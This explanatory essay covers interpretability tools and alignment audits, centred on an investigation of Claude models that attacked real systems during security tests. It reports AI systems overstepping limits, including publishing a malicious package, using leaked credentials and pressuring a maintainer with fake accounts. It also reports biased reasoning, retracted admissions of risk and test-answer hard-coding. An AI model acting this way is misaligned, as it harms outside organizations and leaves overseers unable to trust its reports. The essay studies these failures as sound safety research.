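Researchers can also test a description by editing it. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "grab it", the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. This steered the rhyme as intended about half the time.

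In another test, Opus 4.6 faced a conflict like o3's, in which the user wanted an odd number but the reward was for even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. This made odd answers more common than steering with a random pattern did. They took this as evidence that the description had captured the model's belief about what would be rewarded.

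Šekrst and Geld reply that the state might be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, since steering could affect all three in the same way. The experiment does show that information about the reward influenced the answer, which is relevant to whether a model is serving its user or its grader. But the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

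### The template lens

Anthropic used the template lens, or T-lens, alongside natural language autoencoders when it investigated Claude's break-ins in 2026. The T-lens measures how strongly an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word in a large collection of text. For example, a researcher could average the activations that come before "locked" and check whether an activation from our login function resembles that average.

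The template lens produces only a score for each word, so it can't generate a false explanation. The scores can be hard to interpret for the same reason. "Locked" might refer to an account or a door, and a high score doesn't show what the model represents as locked, or whether it represents the lock as still in place. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) discusses similar tools and notes that they score words with nearly the same meaning separately. It also finds that the text researchers choose to fit a tool can affect which words it reports. The template lens also relies on a collection of text, so it probably has this problem too.

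Anthropic treats agreement between the two tools as meaningful evidence that a concept was present in the activations. This makes sense because the tools tend to fail in different ways, and a detail the verbalizer made up wouldn't raise a word's score on the template lens. But both tools could correctly detect a concept without showing what role it played. A model that writes "this is only a simulation" has to represent simulations in some way, whether or not it believes the sentence.

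Partly for such reasons, Anthropic put more trust in the models' chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions, which its researchers have more experience interpreting. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic requested, similarly predicts that another word-scoring tool, the Jacobian lens, will be limited but useful, for instance for generating hypotheses during audits.

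### How many explanations fit one network?

Even a complete record of a network's activations may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list the possible explanations and check each one. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed from simpler steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

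Researchers usually look for such an explanation in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both:

- They looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that give the right answers without the rest. They found 85 perfect ones. They then assigned a logical step, such as "and" or "or", to each neuron in a circuit, and kept the assignments that always matched the neurons' activity. On average, there were about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.
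- They started from two possible algorithms and searched for neurons that could be carrying out the steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and checked that both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations from the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, but didn't remove the problem.

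These counts include cases where the same algorithm appears to run in different neurons, so they overstate how much the explanations differ on what the network computes. Language models are also much larger than these networks and learn far more tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to them, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why.

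They also discuss the reply that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions, and they use whichever is more convenient. Likewise, an engineer who only wants to predict or control a network could use any explanation that lets them do so reliably.

I think the reply works when the remaining explanations agree about every case the engineer cares about.

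Looking inside a model doesn't help much with identifying its motives. The explanations "the model wrote 37 for the user" and "the model wrote 37 for the grader" predict different behaviour when a test is faulty. If the internal evidence fits both, researchers still need an experiment to tell them apart.

### Models with planted behaviours

Researchers can measure how well these tools work by testing them on models whose traits they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was responding to impossible coding problems with code that just stores the expected test answers, and presenting it as a complete solution.

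Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. Some only imitated evasive answers, while others also received a penalty for confessing.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the guesses was right. These are some of the success rates:

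| Tool the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Dictating the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools relied on a helper model to write many varied prompts and didn't use activations. Tools that used activations helped somewhat on the models that were easiest to audit, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models penalized for confessing, they made the agent slightly less successful than it was with chat alone. Steering models towards honesty did harm because they often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed false leads.

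Sparse autoencoders made a clear difference in a few cases. With a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. With a model that stored test answers, the tool found features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. A stronger agent might have investigated those features, so the low scores partly reflect the agent's limitations.

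Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in its grader. Its training data included invented research about 52 of these flaws, including favoring chocolate in recipes, and the model learned to exploit 47 of them while hiding the reason. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could discover this motive without seeing the training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the flaws in the grader.

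The verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its training had also included the invented research. That probably helped the agents find the motive. It also means the verbalizer could have identified the chocolate as one of the known flaws from its own training, even if the activation it was describing contained only the chocolate.

Success with planted traits may not carry over to traits that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training tends to change a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations, whereas a trait that develops over a long and varied training run may be spread more widely. Even among planted traits, success depended heavily on the planting method. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest,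 which had learned from conversations and been penalized for confessing. A motive that arises through reinforcement learning may never have been described to the model in words, so the lower figure could be the better estimate for such a model, but nobody knows how closely either group resembles one.

Each AuditBench model also had a planted behaviour to find, and the agent wasn't penalised if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. Someone auditing an ordinary model doesn't know whether it has a hidden motive, and has to decide which of the ten guesses, if any, to believe.

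## What did Claude believe when it attacked real systems?

In 2026 Anthropic investigated a behaviour that nobody had planted in its models. During security tests, several Claude models had entered real organizations' computer systems. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

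In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic has released the transcript, so nobody disputes what the model did, but it is much harder to establish whether it acted because it thought PyPI was part of the exercise.

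### Two accounts, six weeks apart

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed the intrusions mainly to Claude believing, "arguably reasonably" but wrongly, that the systems it found were simulations. Anthropic therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but added that Mythos 5 had gone too far regardless of what it believed.

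The evidence for this belief comes from the model's chain of thought. Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and not okay. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognize the authorities that vouched for the websites' identities, and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The authorities were genuine and the year was correct.

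Outside critics soon objected that a chain of thought can be misleading, and that a model may adopt whatever belief lets it continue its task. They asked whether Anthropic had examined the model's activations, or had inserted the thought "this looks like the real world" and checked whether the model stopped attacking.

In late August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported two preliminary findings, motivated reasoning and recklessness, but left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) again reported recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. It replaced "motivated reasoning" with "biased reasoning", a slightly weaker claim because reasoning can be biased without a motive.

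Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude said. It said it had done so because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

### Four explanations

At least four explanations fit what Mythos 5 did:

- sincere error, in which it weighed the evidence honestly, trusted the prompt and got the answer wrong;
- motivated reasoning, in which it favoured the simulation theory because that theory let it continue;
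- indifference, in which it didn't matter to the model whether the systems were real;
- momentum, in which it kept going mainly because it had already started.

Convincing the model that its target is real should stop the attack if the cause was sincere error, but should make no difference if the cause was indifference. If the cause was momentum, the model's own recent actions should affect what it does next more than evidence that the target is real.

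Motivated reasoning is the hardest to test, because a model could fully believe a conclusion it had reached for bad reasons. Even a perfect method of reading beliefs might then correctly show that the model believed it was in a simulation. So researchers have to look at how the belief responds to evidence and to things that aren't evidence.

### Showing the same evidence to fresh copies

Anthropic took the tool outputs Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the original run, the model clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions (three cases). It described the output as part of the simulation for 72% and didn't address the question for 27%.

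Mythos 5 could therefore recognize the evidence. But the comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers asked the copies directly, and the copies hadn't spent hours in an exercise whose prompt ruled out internet access. An honest reasoner given that prompt would also start out expecting a simulation.

That expectation should weaken as evidence of a real system accumulates. Suppose the model starts at 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each output is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent outputs would multiply the odds of a real system by 2^7 = 128, making it the more likely explanation. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions. The actual shift per output would be smaller, because many outputs weren't independent and a good simulation would also look realistic. Still, the prompt is a better excuse for the model's first mistakes than for its later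 ones.

The model also interpreted evidence against its theory as support for it. After finding many real internet domains, it concluded that the simulation was very elaborate. When security companies' scanners installed its package, the model thought they were scripted actors.

All this counts against a sincere mistake, at least if being sincere means weighing the evidence fairly, but it doesn't establish a motive. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that a website was fake. It was right about that in training, but it carried the same assumption into a situation where it was wrong. Anthropic looked for a single root cause of the bias and didn't find one.

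### Asking the model about harm

The researchers also cut the transcript off at many points, asked the model there whether its actions might affect real systems, and sampled its answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of answers. The figure had dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

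An honest reasoner should have become more worried as the evidence accumulated. The decline in worry fits motivated reasoning, since admitting the danger would have meant abandoning more and more work, but it also fits a tendency to continue what was already under way.

However, the model's stated belief seems to have depended heavily on the text in its context. Software condensed the long transcript twice during the run. After the second time, acknowledgements rose from almost nothing to about 40%, although the model's situation was the same.

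In another comparison, the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. This raised admissions of possible harm from 13% to 27%, though most of the private answers still didn't acknowledge any. A sincere belief about PyPI shouldn't depend on who will read the answer, so Anthropic takes the result as a sign that the model holds back its concerns when it communicates with people. But calling the question private may also suggest to the model that it has something to confess.

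Mythos 5 also changed its answers when questioned. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it gave a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1% and 2%.

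Nothing had happened between the two answers to make a simulation more likely. Anthropic argues that when such answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of what the model believed. The model may also have had no settled belief to report and produced a new estimate each time, as language models do when someone asks them to reveal a secret number they never chose.

### Re-running edited transcripts

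Answers to questions are only statements, so the researchers also tested what Mythos 5 did. They edited the transcript at two points, one where the model was exploring what it could reach and one where it was about to commit to uploading the package. Some edits added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate information, and others added signs of a fake one. The researchers then let the model continue from each point and compared its actions.

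At the second point, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of runs without the added signs of reality and 88% with them. But it acted outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, about 45% of the time either way. In one re-run, it wrote that it was probably looking at the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

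This is the best evidence against sincere error. If believing it was in a simulation made the attack acceptable to the model, weakening that belief should have made attacks less common. But the edits may have changed what the model wrote more than what it believed. When the researchers asked afterwards whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the model acknowledged this in 17% of the runs with signs of reality and 10% of the unedited runs, and the margins of error overlapped. So we can't be sure that the 88% reflects an equally large change in belief.

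A blunter edit did change the model's actions. When the researchers added one line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

The model didn't ignore the line, so it wasn't completely indifferent to whether its target was real. The results fit a model that avoids real targets only when it is certain they are real. That is reckless even if the model's doubts are sincere. A demolition crew that hears voices in a supposedly empty building should stop without waiting for proof that people are inside.

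The other evidence of indifference is weak. In five places, the model responded to signs that its environment was real by saying that its next step would work either way. None of these steps was harmful, so the remarks may have been purely practical. The model also never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real.

To test for momentum, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the decision:

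| Turns since the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A few turns of the model's own activity were enough to override the instruction in most runs. Anthropic suspects that the same momentum affected how the model interpreted new evidence. But language models may simply give more weight to whatever they read last. Researchers could test between the two explanations by filling those turns with harmless, unrelated work and checking whether the instruction loses its effect just as quickly.

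The re-runs have some general weaknesses. They start partway through a transcript that already contains questionable actions by the model, and the model may tend to continue them. Other language models graded most of the results. Anthropic is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

### What the activations added

Anthropic used the template lens and natural language autoencoders to look for doubts that Mythos 5 hadn't written down. When the model described its environment as simulated, the template lens detected words expressing uncertainty, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The autoencoders' descriptions indicated a real environment in 44 of the 234 actions where the model had called it simulated.

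The first difference is small. The second result depends on what "real" means in a description. In one description, "a real Stripe Checkout page" had loaded. This could mean that the model privately knew it was on the internet, or only that the page was a working checkout rather than an error message.

The autoencoder's descriptions also showed signs of rationalization in 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model denied doing harm. In one case, it described the model as building a justification for continuing. The model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the description may have reflected the kind of text being written rather than a hidden motive. Anthropic considers the interpretability results inconclusive by themselves, and it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

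Mythos 5 probably gave some weight to the simulation theory, but it held on to the theory for poor reasons and acted in ways the theory couldn't justify. Biased reasoning and momentum together explain most of the results. The experiments don't show whether the bias came from a wish to finish the task or from a training habit that happened to have the same effect.

### Similar actions, different explanations

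Three other Claude models also attacked real systems. Anthropic has made only a limited assessment of one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which tried several times to give up its task but couldn't because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic studied two in more depth: an internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, and Claude Opus 4.7, which found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. The same methods gave a different explanation for each:

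| Model | What it said about its target | When researchers added signs of reality | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | part of a simulated internet | it acted about as often | a flat statement that the host was on the public internet |
| Internal research model | part of a sealed replica of the internet | it left that target alone but looked for another | an inserted thought that the target was real |
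| Opus 4.7 | a real company taking part in the exercise | it acted about as often | a note prohibiting access |

Opus 4.7 wrongly believed it had permission. In answers to follow-up questions, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorized to access the system. Adding a record that showed an established business barely changed how often the model acted against the company, from 69% to 67%. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of those cases were harmless reading. A firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero.

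The attribution is fairly convincing because Claude's actions followed what it had learned about permission. The mistake was still careless. When the researchers replayed key moments, Claude questioned its authorization in only 1.5% of the re-runs, but whenever they asked who had granted permission, it conceded that it had none.

The internal research model did try to find out whether the internet was real, spending about 50,000 tokens on tests, but it reached the wrong conclusion. It was biased too, labelling 31% of its evidence as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy labelled 66% that way. When the researchers let it end the task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its original target. Mythos 5 wasn't given a comparable test, so we don't know whether it would also have ended the task.

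The research model also admitted bias more often than Mythos 5. It admitted at least some of the bias in every answer, though the question was leading because it listed the ways the model had favoured one side. Mythos 5 admitted bias only about 23% of the time when asked about its own transcript.

In July, when Anthropic knew of only three models, the research model looked the best behaved because it eventually recognized a real company and stopped. But when Anthropic re-ran the transcript from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending this way, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But it might never have stopped if whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next.

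Opus 4.7 looked worst in July because it knowingly continued attacking a real company. By September, Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, whose reasoning had sounded more innocent. In this case, relying on the chains of thought had made the model that was better at explaining away the evidence look less concerning.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, and the two can extend it. METR had published no findings from the investigation by early December 2026. An October review by METR staff, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's August risk report, so it isn't an independent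 investigation.

The best outside evidence comes from a separate incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026).

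AISI was cautious from the start about what the model believed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes AISI researchers in August, who were unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it had believed it was in a fictional test.

In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reported experiments in simulated versions of that test. Mythos 5 frequently decided that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. Other companies' models showed similar results, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

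This supports the September account over the July one, and it comes from researchers who don't work for Anthropic. But the people in these experiments really were simulated, so a model could reach the right conclusion by a bad argument. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it recognized the simulation.

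The same problem arises in Anthropic's own simulations, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as deceiving someone or breaking into an outside system, in 82% of runs. In about a quarter of those runs, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. Its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions in 31% and 33% of runs, and only when they said the environment was simulated.

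XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they noticed the test. Some evidence supports the training explanation. Anthropic trained another version of Mythos 5 on more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, including impossible ones where the right response was to give up. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8, while the released model averaged 4.1. But that comparison also took place in simulations, where a model that respects limits and a model that has noticed the test could behave equally well.
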